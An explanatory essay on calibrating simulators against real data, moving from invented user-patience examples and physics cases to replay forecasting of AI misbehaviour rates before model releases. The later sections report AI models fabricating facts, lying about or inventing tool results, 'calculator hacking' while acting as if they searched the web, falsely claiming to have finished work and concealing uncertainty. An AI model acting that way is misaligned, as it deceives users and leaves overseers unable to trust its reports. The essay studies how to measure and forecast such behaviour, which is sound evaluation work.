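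Physicists planning LISA, a gravitational-wave detector in space, met this problem before they had any data. Cutler and Vallisneri expected noise alone to cause errors of about 0.1% in the measured masses of some black holes. A stronger signal would reduce the noise errors, but it would not affect errors from physicists' approximate formulas for the waves. They estimated that, for the strongest signals, the formula errors in mass and spin could be about ten times the noise errors. Repeating the measurement with many nearly identical detectors would not average out the formula errors.

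*Systematic bias in LISA ringdown analysis due to waveform inaccuracy* (2025) defines a signal model as accurate when its systematic errors are smaller than the statistical ones. By that standard, the same simulator can be accurate enough for a thousand conversations but not for a million, because statistical errors shrink as data accumulates. In the black-hole study, with between 100,000 and 1.6 million data points, mass estimates from the five versions of the simulator differed by 2 to 20 times their reported statistical uncertainty.

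### An illustration with impatient users

The numbers in this example are invented. In the simulator, every user leaves after each turn with the same probability θ. Half of the real users leave with probability 0.1 after each turn, and the other half with probability 0.5. The average is 0.30, which is also the share of users who leave after the first turn, so we take 0.30 as the true θ.

Suppose that the logs follow 1,000 users for three turns and then stop. After the first turn 300 users leave, 50 of them patient and 250 impatient. Of the 700 who remain, 170 leave after the second turn. After the third turn 103 of the remaining 530 leave. The most likely θ is the number of departures divided by the number of opportunities to leave:

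(300 + 170 + 103) / (1,000 + 700 + 530) = 573 / 2,230 = 0.257

With logs that stop after one turn, the estimate is 300 / 1,000, or 0.30. With complete logs, patient users stay for ten turns on average and impatient ones for two. The 1,000 users then have 6,000 opportunities to leave, and the estimate is 0.167. The next table shows the share of users that each fit predicts will remain:

| Logs used for the fit | θ | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 10 turns | After 20 turns |
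|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 0.300 | 70% | 34% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| First three turns | 0.257 | 74% | 41% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Complete conversations | 0.167 | 83% | 58% | 16.2% | 2.6% |
| Real users | – | 70% | 43% | 17.5% | 6.1% |

The three-turn fit is within about 4 percentage points of the real shares at every turn used to fit it. But it predicts that 5.1% of users remain after ten turns, when 17.5% actually do. If a candidate model misbehaved only in conversations longer than ten turns, the simulation would contain too few of those conversations, and its forecast of misbehavior would be too low by a factor of 3.4. Fitting to complete logs nearly corrects the prediction at turn ten but makes the one at turn three much worse. No single θ can match the real shares at both turns, and none of the three estimates describes either kind of user.

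The bias formula explains the estimate of 0.257. The simulator's output at each turn is θ, so the sensitivity is 1 and the bias is the average discrepancy. Impatient users leave first, which lowers the leaving rate among those who remain from 30% at turn one to 24.3% at turn two and 19.4% at turn three. Relative to 30%, the discrepancies are 0, −5.7 and −10.6 percentage points. Weighting them by the 1,000, 700 and 530 users present gives a bias of −4.3 points, which is the difference between 0.30 and 0.257.

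The standard error for this fit is about 0.29 / √n for n users, which equals the bias at about 46 users. With 10,000 users, the 95% interval for θ runs from 0.251 to 0.263, and 0.30 is 15 standard errors away. With a log as large as OpenAI's, which has 1.3 million conversations, it would be more than 160 standard errors away.

According to *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023), fitting a wrong simulator to different parts of the data may give incompatible parameter values. A developer could check for this, but the check can miss the problem when there is little data. O'Hagan's three estimates from 11 observations, 0.549, 0.562 and 0.533, are all within one standard deviation of one another, although all three are far too low.

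### Do real users leave at a constant rate?

On at least one chatbot platform, users clearly do not leave conversations at a constant rate. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports the lengths of 531,044 conversations on the platform Chai from a single day. Half of them ended within ten messages, but 1.2% went past 500. If users left at a constant rate and half had gone by message ten, fewer than one conversation in a trillion would reach 500. The lengths also spike at 70 messages, because users who don't pay can send only 70 messages a day.

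The constant-rate simulator can fail badly for some products, but it is a reasonable approximation for the customer service chats that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyses. In these production chats, 24.3% of conversations have a single user turn, the median is three turns, and the 95th percentile is ten. A constant leaving probability of 0.243 would give the same median and would send about 6% of conversations past ten turns, compared with at most about 5% in the real data. The fit may be close because many customers leave once they have an answer.

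Designers sometimes assume that users lose patience during a conversation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a simulated user becomes more likely to stop answering as the assistant keeps asking questions. The researchers heuristically chose the setting that controls this increase. Individual people may well behave this way, but when they differ in patience, the leaving rate in the logs can fall even if nobody becomes more patient. A designer who fits one shared patience curve to the logs could therefore get the direction of change wrong for every user.

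The mix of conversation lengths also affects the fitted leaving rate, because the fit weights each turn by the number of users who reach it. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) finds that more than 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one message and one reply. The figure is 67% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. A constant leaving rate fitted to such logs mostly reflects what people do after the first reply, and long conversations have little influence on it.

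Subscription businesses have tracked customers for long enough to test predictions beyond the fitted period. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, give the share of one company's customers who remained after each of 12 years. If we assume that its regular customers leave with the same probability every year, the estimate of that probability is 0.37 when fitted to the first year alone, 0.29 when fitted to three years and 0.23 when fitted to seven, drifting downward as in the invented example. The seven-year fit predicts that 4.6% of these customers will remain after 12 years, but 17.3% did.

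Fader and Hardie fitted a more flexible exponential curve, with an extra constant, to the first seven years of data. It still underestimated survival at year 12 by 54% for regular customers and by 30% for high-end ones. When they instead let the probability of leaving differ between customers, the year 12 forecasts were within 4%. This model keeps each customer's probability constant over time, so differences between customers are enough to explain the drift.

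Pooling can hide those differences. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, imagine a company that gains 10,000 customers a year. A third of them renew each year with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Among customers who joined in 2003, the renewal rate climbs from 63% to 80% in four years, but the company-wide rate rises only to 69% because new customers keep arriving. An analyst who treats that 69% as constant undervalues the customer base by 38%. The logs of a growing AI product also mix new users with old ones, so a steady leaving rate in the pooled data is weak evidence that one θ describes them all.

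## Can the data tell the parameter and the discrepancy apart?

Since leaving out δ biases θ, the natural remedy is to put δ back and estimate both. But the logs measure only reality, which the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation describes as the simulator's output plus δ. Suppose a developer had so many logs that they knew the real curve r(x) exactly. They could still pick any θ at all and make the equation hold perfectly by setting

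δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ)

O'Hagan therefore calls the model non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine θ. The data determine the sum of f and δ, but not how to divide it between them.

In the invented example of impatient users, 30.0% of the remaining users leave after turn one, 24.3% after turn two and 19.4% after turn three. The simulator predicts the same share, θ, at every turn. Each row of this table reproduces the three real percentages exactly:

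| θ | δ at turn 1 | δ at turn 2 | δ at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | −5.7 points | −10.6 points |
| 0.20 | +10.0 points | +4.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 0.10 | +20.0 points | +14.3 points | +9.4 points |

With θ = 0.30, the simulator is right at turn one and then increasingly overestimates departures. With θ = 0.10, it underestimates them at all three turns. Data from ten times as many users would make the percentages more precise but would not help us choose between the rows.

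The rows give different forecasts for longer conversations. If δ has a length scale of about three turns, the estimate of δ has returned to zero by turn ten, and the forecast is just θ. One developer would therefore expect 30% of the remaining users to leave at turn ten, and another would expect 10%. The real share in this example is 10.2%, because nearly everyone still there is patient. So θ = 0.10, which is a third of the true average, happens to give an excellent forecast for turn ten, while the true average gives a bad one, and the developers could not have learned this from the first three turns.

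O'Hagan notes that in simulators with many parameters, different parameter values often produce almost identical predictions, which modellers call equifinality. A change in one parameter can then offset a change in another, as well as a change in δ.

### The prior makes the choice

A Bayesian fit still produces a posterior for θ, because the prior makes small, smooth discrepancies more probable than others. The estimate of θ therefore depends on the prior's standard deviation σ and length scale ℓ.

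The next table shows how much, using the same three leaving rates, if the developer knows the rates exactly and has a flat prior for θ. For each length scale, σ takes the value that makes the data most probable. The last column shows how well each length scale explains the data relative to the shortest, which has a score of 1.

| Length scale ℓ | Best σ | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation of θ | Relative likelihood |
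|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 5 points | 0.246 | 0.037 | 1 |
| 3 turns | 9 points | 0.258 | 0.072 | 2.9 |
| 5 turns | 14 points | 0.280 | 0.117 | 4.6 |
| 10 turns | 32 points | 0.388 | 0.261 | 7.1 |

The data are the same in every row and contain no noise, yet the estimate ranges from 0.246 to 0.388. The highest estimate is above all three leaving rates, and its 95% interval covers almost every possible value of θ. The data favour a length scale of ten turns over one of three by only about 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence. A smooth curve rarely falls by ten points in two turns unless its overall variation is large, so a longer length scale comes with a larger σ. The length scale and σ can increase together with little effect on the fit.

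Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026) show the same trade-off in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, using artificial data on falling balls with 45 height measurements per drop. Their simulator ignored air resistance and had two calibration parameters, the initial height and the acceleration due to gravity. They drew the discrepancies from Gaussian processes with ten different length scales and made 50 datasets for each length scale. The estimates of both calibration parameters were good throughout, but the estimates of the noise variance, the size of the discrepancy relative to the noise, and the length scale varied much more.

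If the length scale ℓ is below about a tenth of the observed period, the discrepancy is so jagged that it looks like measurement noise. The discrepancy becomes a slow trend when ℓ is close to the whole period, and a change in the calibration parameters could also produce that trend. Soleimani and colleagues used a prior that excluded the shortest length scales.

Soleimani and colleagues estimated height and gravity well because their artificial discrepancies had the same kind of distribution that they assumed in the fit. O'Hagan warns that estimates of physical parameters will be biased unless the real discrepancy is of the kind the prior describes. For example, when Soleimani and colleagues analysed a real basketball drop, they fixed gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared and estimated the initial height at about 49 metres, which was too high. A discrepancy that was negative early in the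 fall and positive later offset the error. They conclude that the data mainly identified the height and the discrepancy together.

Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* that the prior for δ can influence the posterior for θ however much data the analyst collects, whereas in most Bayesian problems enough data eventually outweigh the prior. They advise tightly constraining at least one of δ and θ. In their worked example, which estimates 11 parameters of a model of compressed tin, they constrain δ as tightly as possible by assuming there is no discrepancy. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates have the biases of an ordinary regression.

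### Prediction survives, but only near the data

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan tested the method in 2014 on the imaginary machine with friction, whose true β is 0.65. They added a zero-mean Gaussian process for δ and fitted the model to data with efforts up to 4.

According to O'Hagan, the posterior for β became much wider and more data no longer made it worse, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies, and the best-fitting β requires a much smaller discrepancy than the true β does, even though friction causes the larger discrepancy.

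Predictions within the range of the data were much better. At an effort of 1.5, the method predicted the machine's output well, and more data improved the prediction. At an effort of 6, more data did not help, because none of it came from efforts above 4. The prediction there was still acceptable, but O'Hagan reports that it deteriorates at higher efforts, where the method falls back on the calibrated simulator.

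Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that the success within the range is general. For data without noise, they showed that the error of the corrected prediction is at most

C × h^ν × ‖r − f(·, θ)‖

h measures the largest gap between observations, ν is the assumed smoothness of the discrepancy, and C is a constant. The last factor measures how large and how rough the simulator's error is at a given θ. This factor is finite for every θ that the prior allows, so as the observations fill the range and h shrinks to zero, the prediction error vanishes even if θ is wrong. With noisy data, the prediction also converges to the real curve, and its variance converges to the noise variance. The proofs assume a simulator that runs quickly and a covariance function from the Matérn family, which is a common choice.

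Tuo and Wu also compared this with smoothing the real data without any simulator. Calibration does not make the error shrink at a faster rate, although it can reduce it by a constant factor. When a developer has dense logs, accurate predictions within their range are therefore not evidence for the simulator. The correction would eventually produce them for almost any smooth simulator, including one in which users never lose patience.

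### Ruling out some discrepancies

Engineers would know that friction vanishes at zero effort and grows from there. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan built this knowledge into the Gaussian process with four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0, δ′(1.5) < 0

The dash denotes a slope. With these conditions, the estimate of β came close to the true value.

The condition δ′(0) = 0 does most to identify β. Reality is βx + δ(x), so its slope at zero effort is β + δ′(0). If δ′(0) could take any value, so could β. With δ′(0) fixed at zero, β must equal the slope of the real curve at zero effort, which is 0.65. The data do not quite reach zero effort, so the fit relies on the smoothness of δ to extrapolate to zero. The two conditions on the slopes at higher effort rule out discrepancies that rise where friction makes the real discrepancy fall.

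The corresponding condition for the patience simulator is that δ is zero at turn one. Since 30 of every 100 users left at that turn, this gives θ = 0.30, whatever happens at later turns. But this estimate is correct only if impatience caused every departure at turn one. If ten of those 30 users had been called away from their desks, the true θ would be 0.20 and δ would be +10 points at that turn. The logs would be identical, so the developer would have to learn why users left from another source, such as interviews.

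Someone who already knew θ well would have little need to calibrate it. O'Hagan points out that knowledge of the discrepancy, δ, is therefore crucial. To extrapolate, the developer also needs to know how δ behaves outside the range of the data, which he describes as seriously challenging.

Weaker knowledge can also help. Collins and colleagues mention priors that favour small, smooth discrepancies, and constraints that make δ positive or monotonic (only rising or only falling). For the basketball, Soleimani and colleagues used a threshold, setting the discrepancy to zero wherever it was smaller than 0.3. The estimated initial height fell from about 49 metres to 46.6, much closer to the nominal height. Air resistance is negligible while the ball is still slow, so with the threshold, the early measurements determined the height without a correction. They had to choose 0.3 themselves, based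 on the scale of the data and a belief about the measurement noise.

### What the estimate converges to

Even without constraints, the estimate of θ usually settles on some value as data accumulate. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (Tuo and Wu, 2015) derives that value for a simplified version of the method. This version assumes a fast simulator, no noise, no prior for θ and a known correlation function for δ, and it estimates θ by maximum likelihood.

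They compared the simplified Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate with θ*, the parameter value that minimises the average squared gap between the simulator and reality. θ* is called the L2 best fit because the L2 norm measures the size of a function by its squared values. The simplified Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate generally converges to a different value, which minimises another norm of the gap. This norm comes from the Gaussian process prior and penalises roughness as well as size, so a small error that oscillates quickly can have a much larger norm than a big smooth one.

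Tuo and Wu demonstrate this with three imaginary simulators and 11 observations. The first simulator's error is a large, smooth hump. The third's is a sine wave whose typical size is less than a quarter of the hump's. The fit selects the simulator with the lowest value of rᵀΦ⁻¹r, where r is the list of errors at the 11 points and Φ is their correlation matrix under the prior. The first simulator scores 12.6 and the third 17,979, so the fit selects the first, even though the third is closer to reality at every point. Estimating the length scale from the same data did not change the choice, but fixing it at less than about a quarter of the range did.

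Whether this choice is wrong, as Tuo and Wu call it, depends on how the developer will use the simulator. A smooth hump is easy to learn from 11 observations and subtract, while a sine wave is harder. Their 2017 paper supports this interpretation, because the norm that selects the hump also appears in the error bound for corrected predictions. A developer who plans to apply the correction therefore has some reason to prefer the Kennedy-O'Hagan value, but one who plans to run the tuned simulator without it should prefer the value with the smallest uncorrected error.

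Tuo and Wu's alternative, L2 calibration, has two steps:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the real observations, without using the simulator.
2. Choose the θ that brings the simulator closest to that curve in average squared distance over the whole range.

They prove that this converges to θ*, at the best possible rate under their assumptions. Step 2 does not need a prior for δ. They also show that the Kennedy-O'Hagan estimate converges to θ* if the length scale shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate, but they give no rule for choosing the length scale for a dataset of fixed size.

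L2 calibration gives every condition in the range equal weight. For the patience simulator, it averages the three leaving rates and gives θ = 0.246. The ordinary regression, which gives more weight to turn one, gave 0.257. Both are below the true average of 0.30. For the machine running at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the target of L2 calibration is 0.566, the same value the ordinary regression gave. L2 calibration makes θ identifiable by defining it as the value that fits best on average. That definition suits a tuning parameter, but the best-fitting value of a physical parameter may be far from its true value.

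### Discrepancies that θ cannot imitate

Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, builds a definition like this into the prior for δ. If θ minimises the average squared gap, the numerator of the bias formula must be zero:

∫ s(x) δ(x) dx = 0

where s(x) is the simulator's sensitivity to θ. Mathematicians describe two functions that satisfy this condition as orthogonal. The condition only allows discrepancies that would not have biased an ordinary regression.

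An ordinary Gaussian process almost never satisfies the condition. Plumlee therefore changes its correlation function r(x, x′), which for a single parameter becomes

r(x, x′) − h(x) h(x′) / H

with h(x) = ∫ s(u) r(x, u) du and H = ∫∫ s(u) s(v) r(u, v) du dv. The term after the minus sign removes the part of the discrepancy that resembles a change in θ. What remains is orthogonal to s with probability one.

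This makes the posterior for θ narrower and easier to interpret. Plumlee tested it on a simulated ball falling through air, using a simulator without air resistance and eight height measurements. With the ordinary prior, the posterior for the simulator's curve stayed wide even when the measurements were very precise. With the orthogonal prior, it narrowed as the noise decreased. The method requires the simulator's sensitivities and some integrals, which Plumlee approximates by averaging over sampled conditions.

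The same ball shows why the resulting θ need not be physically true. In Plumlee's units, the ball starts with a velocity of −1, and the true acceleration due to gravity is 10. Over the first unit of time, the simulator matches the real ball's position, speed and acceleration better with a starting velocity of −1.5 and a gravity of 6 than with the true values. The lower gravity compensates for the missing air resistance, so a fit that minimizes the distance between the curves will produce a similarly low value.

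Plumlee accepts this and treats θ as dependent on the real system, the simulator and the chosen measure of error. In another example, the simulator is a straight line, θx, and reality is 4x + x sin 5x for x between 0 and 1. Minimising the squared error gives a θ of about 3.6. Counting errors in the slope as well gives about 3.2. Plumlee leaves the choice of measure to the user.

For the machine with friction, the orthogonal prior excludes the truth. The machine's sensitivity is x, which is positive, and friction makes δ negative at every positive effort. The integral of their product is therefore negative, but the prior requires it to be zero. The method cannot recover both the true β and the real friction, however much data the developer collects. For the patience simulator, orthogonality over the first three turns requires the discrepancies to average zero. The only solution is θ = 0.246,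 with discrepancies of about +5.4, −0.3 and −5.1 points.

The orthogonal prior may also make little difference in practice. Soleimani and colleagues got very similar results with it and with the ordinary prior in their falling-ball example. They caution that this similarity does not prove that the orthogonal prior fully separated θ from δ. The prior also does not remove the confusion between δ and the noise when the length scale is very short.

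### What other remedies add

A method that identifies the true θ has to get information from somewhere. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, are unusually explicit about what theirs requires. They split the gap between reality and the simulator into two parts:

r(x) − f(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θₚ)

Here θₚ is the true physical value of θ. The intrinsic discrepancy, a(x), comes from the simulator's simplifications and remains even at θₚ. The other term, the parametric discrepancy, comes from running the simulator at the wrong θ and disappears at θₚ.

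Splitting the gap does not by itself identify θₚ. Li and Xiong prove that θₚ is identifiable if the analyst specifies the average of a(x) in advance and the average of b(x) is not zero. If the average of a(x) is unknown, θₚ is not identifiable. For a simulator with several parameters, the analyst must specify one average of a(x) for each parameter, each taken over a different set of conditions.

For the patience simulator, this requirement means choosing one number, the average discrepancy. The three leaving rates average 24.6%, so the estimate of θ is 24.6% minus the assumed average discrepancy. The estimate is 24.6% if the analyst assumes zero, the default Li and Xiong suggest, and 30% if the analyst assumes the correct value of −5.4 points. Any error in the assumption produces an equally large error in the estimate. Li and Xiong also allow the analyst to assume a zero average over just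 the conditions where the simulator is known to be accurate. Choosing turn one gives 30% again, as long as nobody was called away.

Li and Xiong criticise Bayesian remedies for relying on prior information, but the average they require is also prior information, and they acknowledge that different choices of average define different parameters. Their version has the advantage that a developer can state the assumption in one sentence and ask colleagues whether they believe it.

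When the output is a curve over time, the error can also be split into timing and height. Collins and colleagues describe elastic calibration, which stretches and compresses the time axis until features of the simulated and real curves line up. It then fits the timing and height of those features together, without forcing timing errors into δ. If simulated customers asked for refunds at the right frequency but two turns too late, this would keep the delay separate from the number of requests. The developer still has to decide whether θ or a discrepancy explains each kind of error.

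Collins and colleagues also list fitting several outputs together as a remedy, because one θ then has to explain all of them. Suppose the patience setting in a simulator affects four measurements in the logs, such as how often users leave, complain, repeat a question or ask for a human. But each measurement also has its own discrepancy, so for any θ there are still four discrepancies that, added to the simulator's outputs, match reality perfectly.

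Any improvement therefore depends on how the discrepancies are correlated. With σ at 10 points and ℓ at three turns, θ would have a standard deviation of 8.0 points even if the leaving rate at the first three turns were known exactly. If all four measurements are equally sensitive to θ and their discrepancies are independent, the standard deviation falls to 4.0 points. If one cause distorts all four in the same way, it stays at 8.0, and treating the discrepancies as independent would make the estimate look twice as precise as it is.

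Measuring the causes separately is more useful than taking another measurement that mixes them. For example, the developer could ask departing users why they left and use the answers to estimate how many had been called away. This would measure part of δ directly, if the users who answered were typical of those who left.

Fitting the emulator first, before estimating θ and δ, mainly keeps the emulator from being confused with δ, as Sung and Tuo explain. The analyst still has to separate θ from δ using the same real observations. Gramacy's wiffle ball fit was staged in this way and still underestimated gravity.

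A developer could also estimate θ by ordinary regression and then fit δ to the remaining error. This always gives a definite answer, which for the patience simulator is θ = 0.257. That answer results from fitting θ first, which leaves δ to fit only the error that adjusting θ could not remove. The estimate of θ therefore has the same bias as it would without δ.

Fitting in stages helps when one stage uses new data. For example, a developer could give deliberately wrong answers to randomly chosen users and measure how much more often they leave than users in a comparison group. Users who are called away would appear in both groups and cancel out. If this experiment gave an estimate of 0.20 for θ, the logs would then determine the discrepancies as +10.0, +4.3 and −0.6 points.

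## How large is the discrepancy when real conversations are replayed?

OpenAI has measured real discrepancies, unlike the invented ones in the patience example. After each release, it can compare the simulated rate of a misbehaviour with the rate in actual traffic. The multiplicative error is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, and OpenAI reports a median of 1.5 for its replay forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21.

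### The forecasting procedure

A replay forecast is the share of the candidate model's new responses that the graders flag. Williams and colleagues use the term "prefix" for the part of each real conversation that the candidate continues. Before finalising the graders' instructions, they run an automated audit of the new responses to find kinds of misbehaviour they are not yet tracking.

They write X → Y for model X replayed on the logs of model Y, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is the rate in 5.4 → 5.2. (OpenAI released no GPT-5.3 in this series of reasoning models.)

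About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each supplied about 200,000. The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour, eleven of which cover disallowed content, such as harassment or praise for extremists. Most of the other nine cover kinds of deception, such as inventing tool results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the following day, so the final forecasts were made after the release but without knowledge of the results. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made replay look worse by comparison.

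### Accuracy against simple baselines

Developers first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Across the three launches, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54%).

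Three of the older tests' six failures were in the extremism category. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the scores did not change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7. If we include the smaller changes too, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

Replay did not clearly beat an even simpler baseline, which assumes that every rate stays the same as under the previous model. Williams and colleagues scored forecasts by how improbable they made the observed counts. By this measure, replay beat the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but was slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The forecasts they registered before the release did no better, also beating the baseline in 11 categories.

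The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts in 127 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 322, and GPT-5.2's had been 268. Without this category, replay would have had the better average. But replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2 did, and without that success its average would have been worse by a much larger margin.

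Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed a lot. It beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group. A developer also can't know in advance which categories will change that much. The result still supports using replay to warn of large changes, which is probably what matters most before a release.

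They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across all three launches. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model. In the published data for the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation with real rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The median errors are also close, at about 1.47 and 1.53.

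The worst forecast error was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. In replay, the rate was forecast to fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses under GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

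Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the automated audit works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of the simulated deployment would have caught it before release. But this test was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behaviour. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour.

### Environment error and prefix error

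A replay forecast can fail because the new model's users write different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own logs after the release. The model and prefixes were the same as in deployment, so any difference from the real rate, apart from sampling noise, must have come from the environment.

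With r for the rate of a misbehaviour, the whole error is a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right is the prefix error and the second is the environment error. If old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right, even though both parts of the simulation are wrong.

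The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5×. The error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their simulation generated responses with different software from the system that serves real users. They have since fixed this.

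Prefix error may also depend on how old the logs are. The team found that, in the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was changing system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so user behaviour may not be the cause. The team had sampled from long periods and now thinks the most recent traffic would have been a better choice.

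In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warned of "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates, which were visible when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own logs. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median environment error of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be sampling noise, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

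In the July document, OpenAI also forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying both models on GPT-5.5's logs and comparing the two simulated rates. If the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime.

### Simulated tools

A coding agent's environment includes every tool it calls. Williams and colleagues tested their simulated tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 continued it from the same starting points, while a second language model wrote the tools' replies.

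To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 discriminator the real and simulated continuations of the same task, in random order, and asked which was real. If the discriminator could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half of the time. With a basic tool simulator, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original tool results and the other aids. Each aid helped separately, and their benefits added up.

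A win rate near 50% shows that typical simulated runs look real, but it is a weak test for rare events. Suppose a simulator is indistinguishable from reality in 99% of runs, and the discriminator always identifies the simulated run in the remaining 1%. The simulated run would win 0.99 × 50% of the time, which is also 49.5%. If that 1% contained all the tool failures that provoke misbehaviour, the forecast rate of misbehaviour could still be far too low.

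Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct test. OpenAI reports that when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, the rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is good evidence that replay reproduces the real rates for kinds of misbehaviour common enough to be counted.

The discriminator results have not stayed at 49.5%. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, the discriminator picked the simulated run over the real one 42% of the time. The discriminator was now Sol, so this may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulator. The forecast was still useful, because it indicated that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of Sol. Some simulations started from employees' work with a pre-final version of Sol, which would have reduced the prefix error.

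### Public conversations as prefixes

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The prefixes were deliberately less realistic, and the average error against real rates was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private logs. The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

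The loss of accuracy was surprisingly small for conversations that were two to three years old, but it was uneven. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the six categories that depend most on tools or long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, the multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the situations where such failures occur.

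Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning expressed doubt.

### Replay in Kennedy and O'Hagan's terms

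The parts of a replay correspond to the terms of the Kennedy-O'Hagan equation as follows:

| Term | In a replay |
|---|---|
| Simulator, f | The candidate model, its simulated environment and the grader |
| Control inputs, x | The category of behaviour, the kind of conversation, the tools available and the date |
| Calibration parameters, θ | Almost none |
| Discrepancy, δ | The gap between the real and simulated rates, on a logarithmic scale |
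| Noise, e | Chance variation in the number of flagged responses |

The equation needs two changes to suit rare events. A log contains a count of K flagged responses out of N, so the noise is binomial instead of normal. And δ is easier to interpret on the log-odds scale, where adding any number still gives a rate between 0 and 1. If p is the real rate and s the simulated one, the model is

K ~ Binomial(N, p)

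log[p / (1 − p)] = log[s / (1 − s)] + δ(x)

For a rare misbehaviour, δ is almost exactly log(p / s), so an error by a factor of 1.5 in either direction gives a δ of ±0.41. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, δ is 3.0.

The simulated rate also comes from a count, so part of any measured gap is noise. The variance of log(p / s) due to sampling is roughly

1/k_real + 1/k_sim

where the two k's are the numbers of flagged responses in the real and simulated data. OpenAI uses this formula to judge which of its errors are larger than chance would produce. In the GPT-5.4 study, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means about 246 real cases of calculator hacking. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, it was based on about three simulated cases. The standard deviation is then about 0.6, so a δ of 3.0 is far too large to be chance.

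The third row of the table shows the biggest departure from Kennedy and O'Hagan, whose method is designed to infer θ. Here the prefixes already reflect real users' patience and intentions, and the team did not tune any hidden setting to make the simulated rates match the real ones. The whole gap therefore belongs to δ, so the team doesn't have to divide the error between θ and δ. But the developer learns nothing about hidden quantities such as how many users give up after a wrong answer.

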